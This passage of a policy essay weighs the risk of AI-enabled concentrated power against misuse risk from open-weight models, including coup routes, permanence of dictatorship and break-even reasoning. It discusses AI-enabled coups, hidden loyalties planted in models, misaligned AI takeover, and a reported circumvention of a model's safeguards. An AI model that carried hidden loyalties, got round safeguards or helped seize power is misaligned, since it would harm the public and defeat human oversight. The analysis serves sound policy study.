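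The 23 per cent applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Quoting the figure without these conditions overstates the risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence this century is 80 per cent likely, and solved alignment 50 per cent likely if it comes, should multiply 23 per cent by 0.4 to get about 9 per cent. Solving alignment also removes one deterrent to a coup because, as 80,000 Hours notes, people who suspect that their AI might turn on them are less willing to try to seize power with it.

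The threshold of 25 people also limits what the estimate covers. The estimate would exclude a ruling class of several thousand rich families who owned all the robots and made all the decisions, though most people would call that an extreme concentration of power. It would also exclude gradual disempowerment if nobody ended up in control.

nonplus is open about how rough the numbers are. They mix gut estimates with a simple model, and the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranges around them are wide. Breaking a large question into smaller ones helps a forecaster to be consistent and lets critics see which step they reject, but it adds no new evidence. Small differences of judgement can also grow in a calculation of this type. Suppose, as an invented example, that a route needs four things to happen in turn. A forecaster who gives each a 60 per cent chance gets 13 per cent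 for the whole route. One who says 70 per cent gets 24, and one who says 80 gets 41. No available observation could tell us which of the three is right.

The low figure for company leaders depends on governments being able to see what companies have. It should rise if firms can keep their strongest models secret, and fall if the law makes them disclose what they use internally. Cotra thinks it plausible that, after a fast enough burst of improvement, one company with exclusive use of its AI could quickly develop weapons that threaten even the American military. The government would then be much less able to stop it. If handing AI research to AI speeds it up only a little, rivals will keep up, and every route that depends on a large lead becomes less likely. Routes through a head of government depend more on how quickly armies and ministries replace people with AI, and on whether that AI will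 refuse an illegal order. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was a much likelier danger, with the executive branch controlling model releases and even what the models are trained to value. That view fits nonplus's ranking.

Other writers give much higher numbers. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a LessWrong forum post, puts the chance that stable autocracy is the default outcome of the current path at more than 50 per cent. The estimate draws on the writer's own simulation, in which AI displaces workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond, and the chance to intervene closes around 2027. The writer lists specific ways they expect to be wrong. The two figures measure different things, because a stable autocracy might have far more than 25 people sharing power and might rule only one country.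 Both are individual judgements, and averaging them would be a mistake.

### Why researchers compare lasting dictatorship with mass death

The case for comparing a permanent dictatorship with a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions rests on how long each harm lasts, though many readers will find the comparison strange, even offensive. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would leave the world with roughly its mid-2010s population, and the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship that never ended would determine how everyone lived from then on. People who give moral weight to future generations therefore group permanent dictatorship with extinction, because both would deprive humanity of its future, and treat most other disasters as lesser, however terrible.

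80,000 Hours gives three reasons to think that AI might make a dictatorship permanent. First, people have always been able to resist by withholding their labour or taking up arms, but neither would have much effect if machines did all the work and fighting. Second, a government run by AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims indefinitely after the dictator died. Third, if one power dominated the whole world, no foreign rival could bring it down. Forethought adds that rulers could do without their closest allies, whose defection has ended many past regimes.

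The loss also depends on what such a ruler would do. The people most willing to seize power are often cruel or extremely selfish, and a ruler who began with good intentions would face no consequences for dropping them. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. Even a kind ruler might do lasting damage by locking in the moral views of one time and place. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems shape the future, though it notes that diversity among the powerful has costs as well as benefits.

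Some people think the comparison exaggerates the harm. AI might produce so much wealth that everyone under the regime would live better than today's very rich. A ruler with nothing to fear would also have less reason to censor or torture, since much repression exists to keep rulers in power. 80,000 Hours does not find these arguments particularly compelling but thinks they are worth weighing. The disagreement is partly moral. Someone who cares mostly about whether people are alive and comfortable would consider a rich dictatorship far better than a plague, while someone who thinks people ought to govern themselves may see an endless dictatorship as a loss on the same scale.

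The more important objection is that concentrated power can be reversed, as the fall of many dictatorships shows, whereas deaths cannot. AI may also help to bring dictatorships down. The Carnegie report finds that it gives activists new ways to organise and resist, and that autocrats now find it much harder to hide corruption. If most dictatorships last for decades rather than forever, the chance of one should weigh much less against the chance of a mass-casualty attack than the word "permanent" suggests.

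History supports the objection less than it appears to. Von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that democracy is the exception in human history and depends on conditions that may not last. If automation removes those conditions, a country that loses its democracy has no natural tendency to regain it. The regimes that fell in the past also relied on human soldiers, police and workers, who could change sides. Today's autocracies still rely on them, so the Carnegie findings reflect conditions that full automation would change.

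The argument that an AI-enabled dictatorship would be permanent, however, depends on several conditions. Automation has to reach nearly the whole economy and army, the AI has to keep to the ruler's aims for centuries without drifting or breaking down, and no foreign power can remain able to interfere. If any of these conditions fails, recovery becomes possible, perhaps after great suffering. Nobody can test claims about centuries, and a fair comparison should examine the permanence of mass death too, asking how likely an attack is to end humanity as well as how many people it would kill.

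The objection is strongest against the milder forms of concentration. Governments have broken up monopolies before, a legislature can take powers back from a regulator, and even an autocracy that led the world in AI might lose its lead while its rivals could still resist. Only a takeover that disarmed everyone else would be comparable to extinction. A researcher who accepts that comparison for the extreme outcome that nonplus tried to estimate need not accept it for milder ones, such as a company's power over the price of enterprise AI contracts.

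## Whether releasing weights spreads power

There is good reason to think that publishing weights makes some forms of concentrated power less likely, but the case is weak for others. Supporters of open release usually assume that it makes every form less likely, from an overcharging monopoly to an irreversible takeover. If so, limits on open models lower the risk of misuse but raise the risk of monopoly or tyranny. Otherwise, people who fear concentrated power have much less reason to accept the dangers of open release.

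### Why open weights might spread power

People who download a model have a copy that nobody can take back. They can examine and alter it without permission, and build products on it that compete with those of the leading companies. Soon after October 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed among the benefits of open models that more people could work with AI without relying on a few rich companies. It added that many of these people would lack the computing power to do much, which is still the main objection to the claim that releasing weights spreads power.

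The best evidence that owning a copy matters is an order the US government gave Anthropic on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had got round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and said that other public models could do the same.

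The government decided who regained access first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and ordinary customers got Fable back from the next day. So for four days some officials were allowed to use a model that the public could not. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Nobody has shown that officials abused this power, and a government that had found a dangerous flaw would want to act quickly. But the episode showed that users can lose access to a closed model within hours, without ever seeing the reasons.

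Companies can also change the terms. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, and *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter in the same newsletter, reported that such sudden changes had made developers doubt whether it was safe to build on any single closed provider. Anthropic also adopted a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a customer seemed to be using it to train a rival, but dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it had the right to make it.

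Published weights fully protect only people who run the model themselves, and few can run one as large as Kimi K3. Most rent it from a hosting company, and a government can give orders to hosting companies. The White House once considered, then abandoned, a rule that would have let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a de facto ban on cloud providers serving those models. Under such a rule, a small American firm with no hardware of its own would have lost K3 much as Fable's customers lost Fable, though it could still have turned to a foreign host or a smaller model.

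Researchers can test a published model as often as they like and report results its developer would rather hide, but the weights do not show what data the developer used or what it was trying to achieve. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that users may not know what a model contains or whether it sends their data elsewhere.

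The evidence on competition is stronger. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones even before K3 appeared. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares what customers pay with what they would be willing to pay. Alderson would readily pay ten times today's prices. Without open models to limit prices, a few closed companies could take most of that difference as profit. Even Amodei agrees that open models can widen access and competition.

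### Amodei's structural argument

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic's vision of the future on the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*, reported that Baker had heard from several people that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow.

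Amodei replied on X on 15 August that Baker's side had presented a false choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because of its scaling laws. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) explains that these laws describe how a model's performance improves as its developer puts more resources into building it. The best models therefore go to those who can afford the most computing power, whatever licence the models carry. In Amodei's view, open weights help a little but "shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", who are roughly the leading AI companies and perhaps the hardware firms.

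Suppose a company has a million chips, a university has 500, and both download the same model. The company can run 2,000 times as many copies. This hardly matters if the model is a writing assistant. But if the model can do research, write software or control drones, the company has a workforce 2,000 times the size of the university's, and publishing the weights has not changed that ratio.

How much it matters that one side can run more copies of a model depends on what people need the model for. A newspaper checking a government contract needs one good model for an afternoon, however many copies the ministry has, but an army facing another automated army needs many copies. Open weights therefore protect people better against dependence on a single supplier than against force.

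Controlling the chips that run a model also gives a company less power than controlling the model. A company that alone holds the weights decides what the model will do and who may use it. A company that rents out chips to run K3 offers the same model as its competitors, so a customer who dislikes its terms can move to another host. Amodei's argument is stronger when applied to making chips, because few companies do it. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many developers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, so openness could weaken the AI companies while strengthening Nvidia, their main supplier.

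Scaling laws also don't determine how many companies can keep up. In *Kimi K3*, published by Interconnects in July, Nathan Lambert ranked Moonshot third in the world, ahead of Google and Meta, which have far more money. Moonshot reported that K3 turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. Lambert thinks Moonshot has done this well partly because catching up costs less than leading. This is good evidence that a modestly funded company can stay within months of the frontier. But such a company depends on others to lead, and the leaders still decide what to build next and can use it first.

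Amodei sells closed models, so he benefits if people conclude that open ones do little to spread power. But the argument does not depend on trusting him, because CSET, which sells no models, had pointed to the shortage of computing power years earlier.

### Running a model and training the next one

Publishing a model's weights lets people run and adapt it, but does not enable them to train its successor. In Stanford HAI's *Open-weight models aren't enough*, Landay distinguishes open weights, which let people run a model, from a fully open-source release, which includes data and methods and also lets outsiders judge whether to trust the model and build the next one from it. In Landay's view, almost every lab, American or Chinese, has gone no further than open weights.

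Even running a large model is expensive. K3 uses only a small part of its network at a time, about 50 billion weights by Mowshowitz's estimate, but the whole network has to stay in memory. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* argues more generally that every request costs money to answer, so a company's running costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of customers it serves. At launch, K3 cost only modestly less to use than the leading American models.

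Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of the launch because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use computing capacity that others have already built. Here openness did spread power, since a firm constrained by American export controls could reach customers it couldn't have served alone. But most of the extra capacity belongs to large cloud companies.

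Training costs much more. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and says that the universities whose research made these models possible can barely get access to them. Someone who holds K3's weights therefore has K3 for good but depends on a few companies for anything better, and those companies can change their minds about publishing. Alibaba used to keep its largest models on its own cloud service, announced in July 2026 that it would publish the next one, and could as easily go back.

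The Chinese government could also make that decision for them. President Xi Jinping publicly backed open-source AI in the week of K3's launch, but Mowshowitz expects Beijing to restrict open models abruptly once it decides that they are dangerous. If he is right, much of the world's protection against a few American companies depends on one autocratic government continuing to allow open releases. Existing copies would survive a change of policy, but they would lose value as newer models surpassed them. Lambert, who favours open models, concedes that the freedom to customise them may count for little if closed models get too far ahead.

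### Whether open models deter investment

Some critics think widespread open release would undermine the private industry that produces the models. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote after K3's launch that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI development. Ball argued that they discourage spending on data centres and that an open-weight world would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. As evidence, Ball recalled that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, had lobbied for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups would have trained models and then given them away.

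Lambert accepts that open models slow investment. Strong free models reduce the profits of closed companies, which leaves them less to spend on the next model and leads investors to put in less money. Lambert welcomes this because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities and leaves the leading companies with less power. Mowshowitz thinks the effect on speed is mixed, since each open release also helps other developers catch up, but would expect the loss of profit to matter more if openness were compulsory.

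Any slowdown in 2026 was hard to see. A month after K3's launch, Kahn reported that Anthropic was on course for 65 billion dollars in annual revenue. Customers were evidently still willing to pay for the best closed models when cheaper ones were available. On Ball's argument, we should expect this only while open models are behind. The deterrent would be much stronger if the best model were free.

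State provision is not inevitable either, because companies sometimes give away expensive software to profit from something connected to it, as Google does with Android. Mowshowitz raises this example but doubts that this would be profitable at current levels of AI spending. If governments did pay, the effect on power would depend on what they provided. A government-run service would let officials cut people off, as in June. They could not do this with a published model that the government had paid for, although they would still choose what to train and could stop funding the next one.

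Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, wants to use the loss of profit to slow the race. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Internal and research models would be exempt, and governments could still have access to unreleased ones. This exemption is the proposal's weak point for anyone worried about concentration of power, because a company that had to publish the weights of every model it sold would have a strong reason to keep its best model to itself. Forethought regards exclusive access to such models as one of the main dangers.

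### What public weights do to each route

Public weights cannot block every route to extreme power, and they make some easier. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to...*, Wiblin (2025) discusses three routes with Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report: a coup by an automated army, a private group that builds its own armed force, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle the checks on the office.

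Releasing weights would do little to change the risk of a coup by an automated army, because the robots would still take their orders through the army's own chain of command. Public weights may help a little if parliamentary staff can use a strong model to study what the army is buying.

A private group that builds its own armed force would probably gain from public weights, because a downloaded model can do some of the work of weapons designers, programmers and planners without a provider noticing. The group would still need factories and a lot of money, so public weights would help a billionaire more than a band of extremists. Disruption takes fewer resources, and *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once advanced hacking abilities reach open models, a much smaller group could attack critical infrastructure at a politically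 sensitive moment.

Public weights both help and hurt an elected leader who dismantles checks and balances. Journalists and opposition parties have models that the government cannot withdraw, but the police can use those models without any company's permission. The government also has more chips than its critics and more data about its citizens. Supporters of open release seem too confident that these critics would benefit more than the government, though the opposition would probably do better with public weights than if the government could shut off every strong model.

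Hidden loyalties are harder to conceal in a model whose weights are public, since any researcher can look for them. This protects an army or a ministry only if it uses a published model and researchers know how to find the tampering. Openness also lets anyone alter a published model, plant a loyalty in it and offer the new version as an improvement.

Public weights help most against exclusive access, but only if the open models are close to the best closed ones. They would help much less in the fast takeoff that Cotra describes, where a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. They also don't reveal a model that a company uses only internally.

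If the worry is that an autocracy will overtake the democracies, the effect of releasing weights depends on who releases them. CSET warned that American open models would help rival states keep pace. Since then, the strongest open models have come from China, and each release gives the rest of the world something Beijing could have kept for itself. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t...* points out that North Korea, Iran and Russia may never train a frontier model but can use one that others release. That could help their rulers stay in power at home without making them dominant in the world.

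The routes nonplus rates as most likely run through heads of government, and public weights offer the least protection against a government that already commands an army, police and large data centres. They offer more against companies acting alone, and the most against ordinary market dominance. Someone who supports open release to prevent a dictatorship should therefore expect a smaller benefit than someone who wants cheaper, more reliable AI.

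### Whether restriction concentrates power

Whoever enforces limits on open release gains power over everyone else's AI. The June order shows how much discretion an enforcer can have when it need not give its reasons. Anthropic responded that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Amodei compares such institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. A regulator that had to publish its reasons and answer an appeal within days could still stop a dangerous release, but would find it harder to punish a company for its politics. However, courts protect people only while governments obey them, which weakens Amodei's comparison.

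Some people go further and argue that a degree of concentration is unavoidable if technology favours attackers. If advanced AI made it easy to design weapons that nobody could defend against, society would have to keep such AI out of most people's hands. One such weapon might be mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. An enforcer would have to find and stop unapproved training, which would get harder as training became cheaper, and it would need stronger AI than the people it was policing. On this reasoning, a few actors will control the most capable systems in any safe future, and the practical task is to widen political control over those systems, perhaps by having a legislature vote on their aims.

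The alternative is to distribute power and make society more resilient, with better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and checks on who buys dangerous materials. People who think concentration is unavoidable doubt that resilience alone would be enough. Defences would have to hold against every cheap weapon an AI could design. Deterrence has worked with nuclear weapons partly because few states have them, and it would fail against a terrorist with nothing to lose. Watching every laboratory and every order of genetic material might be more intrusive than restricting the AI. Because nobody can recall a published model, even someone who expects defences to work has a reason to delay release until they are in place.

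This last point is the strongest, and it supports a delay more than a permanent monopoly. The rest of the argument depends on weapons that may never exist and on the assumption that the enforcer must be a single actor. Nuclear controls suggest a middle course. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five states as nuclear powers, which concentrates power, but international inspectors check other countries' facilities and no single state rules the rest. AI would be harder to inspect, because software is easier to hide than a uranium plant.

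Resilience works only if capabilities remain fairly evenly spread. If one group moves far ahead, others cannot defend themselves with the AI they have. Creating a monopoly to prevent this would bring the danger forward, because power would be easiest to seize early on, when a few people control the strongest systems and nobody has settled the rules. The choice therefore depends on how soon cheap weapons of mass killing might arrive and how quickly defences could follow, and neither side has good evidence on either question.

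### Other ways to spread power

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez call the choice between a few secretive companies and powerful open models without safety oversight a "false dichotomy." They argue that society needs institutions between secrecy and unrestricted release, and that open weights alone would not solve the problem. The strongest open models, they say, would be too dangerous for governments to accept, and weaker ones would be safer but would leave the same companies in control.

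Access for outside researchers is the most modest of the alternatives. Independent testers already examine closed models, but the companies decide who gets access, what they may study and how much the public learns. Asawa and Gonzalez want trusted researchers to have secure access to a model's internal workings under rules the company does not write. They compare this with medicine, where a firm develops a drug but outsiders help decide whether it is safe. They point out that during the nuclear age independent scientists understood enough of the physics to challenge government policy, without anyone publishing instructions for a bomb. Such access would help against hidden loyalties and secret capabilities. But it would not give a business another supplier, and a company or government could withdraw it unless the law prevented this.

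Several institutions could also share the capabilities themselves, as Forethought recommends. If a legislature, a court system and independent auditors all had a model as strong as the president's, none would have to take the executive's word about what the model could do. This protects against exclusive access without giving the model to criminals. But it depends on choosing truly independent institutions and continuing to supply them when they become inconvenient.

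Konwinski wants a public research commons, a large shared organisation with its own computing power where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private company. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. Konwinski concedes that it could not match the budgets of the leading companies but expects scarcity to push its researchers towards methods those companies overlook. A commons would also train people to build the next model, which publishing a model does not do. Konwinski's support for the idea is not quite independent of Asawa and Gonzalez's, since they thank Konwinski for feedback on their essay.

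Funding is the obvious difficulty. Asawa and Gonzalez note that the leading labs began with similar public-spirited aims and added for-profit arms because research became too expensive. They propose permanent funding from several sources, though any funder that provides most of the money could still influence the work. A commons would also have to decide whether to publish its own weights. Releasing the weights of near-frontier models would create the same misuse risk as any other open release.

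Rules can also bind the largest companies most. Amodei cites SB 53, a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and supports more demanding tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. Amodei also wants *Pacing the Frontier* to slow only the best models, so that others, including open ones, can catch up. These exemptions are a good answer to Sacks's charge that regulation protects the leaders from start-ups. They help less once a small developer's open model reaches the frontier, because Amodei also supports testing open models as they get close to it, and a small company would find those tests harder to afford.

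Amodei also supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. It could have more technical knowledge than a ministry, but large AI companies would have a strong interest in controlling it, so its membership and funding would matter as much as its powers.

All these substitutes depend on somebody continuing to honour an arrangement. They could restrain a company at least as well as published weights would, since a court can order a company to open its records. But they might all fail at once against a government that ignores its courts, while people who had already downloaded a model would still have it.

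## What it means to weigh one risk against the other

Even someone who knew exactly how much a release would increase proliferation risk and reduce the risk of concentrated power would still have to decide how much more of the first to accept for less of the second. That requires judging how the two harms compare.

### Weight as an exchange rate

The weight a person gives one harm relative to another can be measured by comparing how much one percentage point of risk of each matters to them. Someone who would accept up to three extra points of risk of a catastrophic attack to remove one point of risk of a permanent dictatorship gives dictatorship three times the weight of the attack. The ratio depends on how each harm is defined, since an attack that kills ten thousand people and one that kills a billion deserve very different weights.

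In conversation, people usually say that they care more about concentrated power, or more about pandemics, without saying how much of each they are comparing. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a guide for British officials, warns against setting weights in this way. In its example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety, but if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should have little influence on the choice. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which officials ask how far the options differ on each criterion and how much that difference matters.

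Someone can think dictatorship is the worst thing that could happen to humanity and still find it nearly irrelevant to whether Moonshot should publish its next model, because publishing might hardly change the chance of a dictatorship. The British method combines the size of the difference a choice makes and the importance of that difference into a single weight. For open models, keeping the two separate is clearer, because size is a matter of fact and importance is a matter of values. A researcher who says they "put a lot of weight on concentration" may be referring to either one.

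The guide also gives an example of how much weights can matter. Option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50 to 60 per cent, and lowering two others by five points each, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The other two options score far lower under both sets of weights. Changing the weights can decide between options with similar scores, but it rarely saves an option that scores badly on nearly every criterion.

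### How bad the outcome would be

In its plainest sense, weight is how bad one outcome would be compared with another, and it depends heavily on what a person counts. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes the number of deaths from the loss of the future's value, because misaligned AI systems that seized power might leave most people alive, yet humans would no longer control their own affairs and the future would probably be much worse. Someone who counts deaths would give such a takeover a fairly low weight, while someone who counts the value of the whole future would give it a very high one.

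In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than a takeover by a person. He argues that people who seize power are likely to be unusually callous and self-obsessed, and some would be vengeful or sadistic, whereas developers reward AI systems for being kind and can watch them closely during training. But an AI takeover would mean that this training had at least partly failed, and we know much less about what such a system would want than about what people want.

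Readers of the version on the LessWrong forum, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, disagreed about whether a dictatorship could be nearly as bad as extinction. One thought almost nothing is as bad as extinction, because survivors always have a chance of something better. Another replied that a conqueror who no longer needed anyone's cooperation might kill more than 95 per cent of humanity and replace them with AI, and that this would be ethically little different from extinction.

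Much of that exchange was about facts. The first reader expected a ruler to want other people around, since most human desires beyond the physical ones are about other humans. The second expected AI companions to satisfy the ruler just as well. Either could change their mind about this, and so about how much weight a human takeover deserves, without changing any moral belief.

### What an irreversible loss adds

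People also use "weight" to mean the extra allowance they make for a loss that nobody can undo. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way, so the word needs a narrower meaning. It can mean that a harm is very serious. For example, losing a forest that will never grow back is worse than losing one that will. In economics, it describes a decision that cannot be taken back, so the decision-maker gives up the chance to act on later information.

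Sunstein takes the economic version from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 imagined officials deciding whether to open a virgin redwood forest to loggers. If the officials do not yet know what the forest is worth but expect to find out, they should be willing to pay something to wait. Fisher later set out three conditions for this: costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice must be irreversible. When all three hold, the reversible choice has extra value, which economists call option value.

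Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer thinks a model is 80 per cent likely to be safe, in which case publishing it does 10 units of good, and 20 per cent likely to be dangerous, in which case publishing it does 30 units of harm. Publishing today is worth 2 units on average (8 minus 6). Now suppose six months of testing would show whether the model is safe, but the delay would lose 1 unit of benefit. Waiting, then publishing only if the model is safe, is worth 7 units on average (8 minus 1). If the developer would learn nothing from the tests, waiting only loses the 1 unit. The developer's values are the same in both cases, so the allowance for irreversibility depends on how much the developer expects to learn.

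Either choice can also lead to irreversible losses. Sunstein's example is that cutting fossil fuel use may increase dependence on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible dangers. A published model cannot be recalled, and a government that used AI restrictions to escape all control might be impossible to remove. Fisher's argument favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and a delay of a few months is easier to undo than a permanent licensing system, which officials and favoured companies would have reasons to defend.

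Someone weighing these risks might count permanence twice. If they give dictatorship a high weight because it would never end, they have already accounted for its irreversibility and should not add more weight for the same reason. The option value of delaying a release is separate, since it would exist even if the resulting harm lasted only a year.

Sunstein's other conception makes it harder to weigh the two risks. People who mourn an extinct species often mean that they have lost something unique, which they never valued on the same scale as money. Many people would say the same about self-government and human lives. Sunstein does not conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, and anyone who decides whether to release a model will trade self-government against lives, even without naming a figure. On this view, a weight describes the choices a person is prepared to make and does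 not imply that freedom and lives are the same kind of good.

### Who has to prove the case

A third use of weight concerns what to do when the evidence is thin. Two pieces from the summer of 2025, one from a think tank and one from a magazine, take opposite positions. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. They add that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, would permit powerful open models by default. It argues that governments should restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce, and only on evidence that meets a minimum threshold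 of confidence.

The choice between these defaults matters because there is so little evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing open models and reviewed 37 open model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. If those standards are a fair measure of credible evidence, few developers of advanced models could have met the Brussels condition. Few governments could have met the other condition either, since poor testing produces little evidence of danger or safety.

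Two people could agree exactly on how bad a pandemic and a dictatorship would be and still disagree about the default. In AI Frontiers' commentary, low confidence in an estimate is a reason to give the risk less weight. But an expected harm already accounts for uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities, and discounting it further would give rare disasters almost no weight. A better argument for demanding solid evidence is that a regulator free to act on any speculation could restrict anything.

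Whatever standard of evidence people choose, they should apply it to both risks. The commentary calls for confident evidence of misuse, but its own warning of "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents AI from a handful of companies, is also a projection. Özcan and colleagues ask for proof that releasing a model is safe, but not that withholding it is.

In practice the positions are closer than their defaults suggest. The commentary would accept a legal duty on frontier developers to have outsiders test a model before release and to document the decision. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* would require all developers to cut risks to acceptable levels, whether or not they publish the weights. The answer a default gives can also change with new evidence. In August 2025 the commentary called the advantage that the best models gave bad actors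 "only negligible". A year later, Anthropic's testers watched GLM-5.3 build complete attacks without human help.

### The break-even rule

Leaving other benefits aside, release is better than withholding when:

(weight on concentration × concentration risk removed) > (weight on proliferation × proliferation risk added)

This condition is easier to use when rearranged as a comparison of two ratios. The weight on concentration divided by the weight on proliferation must be greater than the proliferation risk added divided by the concentration risk removed.

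Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and lowers the chance of a dictatorship by 0.1 points. Release is then justified only if dictatorship counts more than twice as much as catastrophe. If release lowers the chance of dictatorship by only 0.02 points, dictatorship has to count more than ten times as much. If release doesn't lower that chance at all, no weight on dictatorship can justify it. And if release makes dictatorship more likely, caring more about dictatorship is a reason to withhold the model.

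The change from 0.1 points to 0.02 raised the required ratio from two to ten. Someone willing to release at 0.1 points would need to care five times as much about dictatorship to stay willing at 0.02, so a seemingly small disagreement about what a release achieves can matter as much as a very large difference in values.

Even a reduction of 0.1 percentage points may be too much to expect from one release. If the total risk of extreme concentration is about 9 per cent, the lower reading of nonplus's estimate, a single model would have to remove about a ninetieth of that risk, though better models will soon overtake it. Keeping open models near the frontier for years might reduce the risk more, but anyone who counts the benefits over those years must also count the misuse.

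The phrase "other benefits aside" excludes a lot. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into four groups: outside scrutiny of models, research, wider adoption, and the sharing of benefits and power. Only the last belongs in the concentration term. The other three count in favour of release and lower the ratio it needs, but a person who counts outside scrutiny as a separate benefit should not also count it as a check on power.

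Calculations like this are known as break-even analysis. Regulators use them when they can't put a number on one side of a comparison, and instead ask how large that side would have to be to match the other. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein's defence of the method, Farber (2014) accepts that it can work when officials know at least an upper or lower limit for the missing quantity, but argues that they often do not. He thinks officials who cannot estimate a risk are also likely to misjudge its limits, and that a simple calculation can make them too confident. His examples of unlikely disasters that agencies failed to foresee include terrorists using passenger jets as weapons and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown.

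Farber's warning about unlikely but very large harms applies to open models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks a release will most likely add 0.01 points to the chance of a catastrophe, but sees a one in ten chance that it will add 2 points. Release looks like an easy choice if the researcher considers only the most likely figure, but the rule should use the average, which is about 0.21 points, or twenty times higher. A small chance that withholding models leads to a dictatorship should be averaged in the same way. Sunstein's earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) says that one reason for special precautions against worst cases is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.

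Applying the rule requires estimates of harm as well as weights. Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* tries to estimate deaths from biological weapons.

### Commey's welfare model

The break-even rule treats a release as a single yes-or-no choice with fixed effects. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares four policies and lets their effects depend on how quickly different people could get a similar model elsewhere. Under controlled access, people can use the model only through a service or by approval. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, one with the default safeguards and the other with minimal restrictions.

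Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one, and sophisticated adversaries often have several. Commey's mathematical model gives each route a yearly rate and adds the rates together to get the adversaries' acquisition rate. Defenders scattered across hospitals, small firms and volunteer projects have a rate too. The average wait is one divided by the rate. With Commey's baseline values, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders have a rate of 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years.

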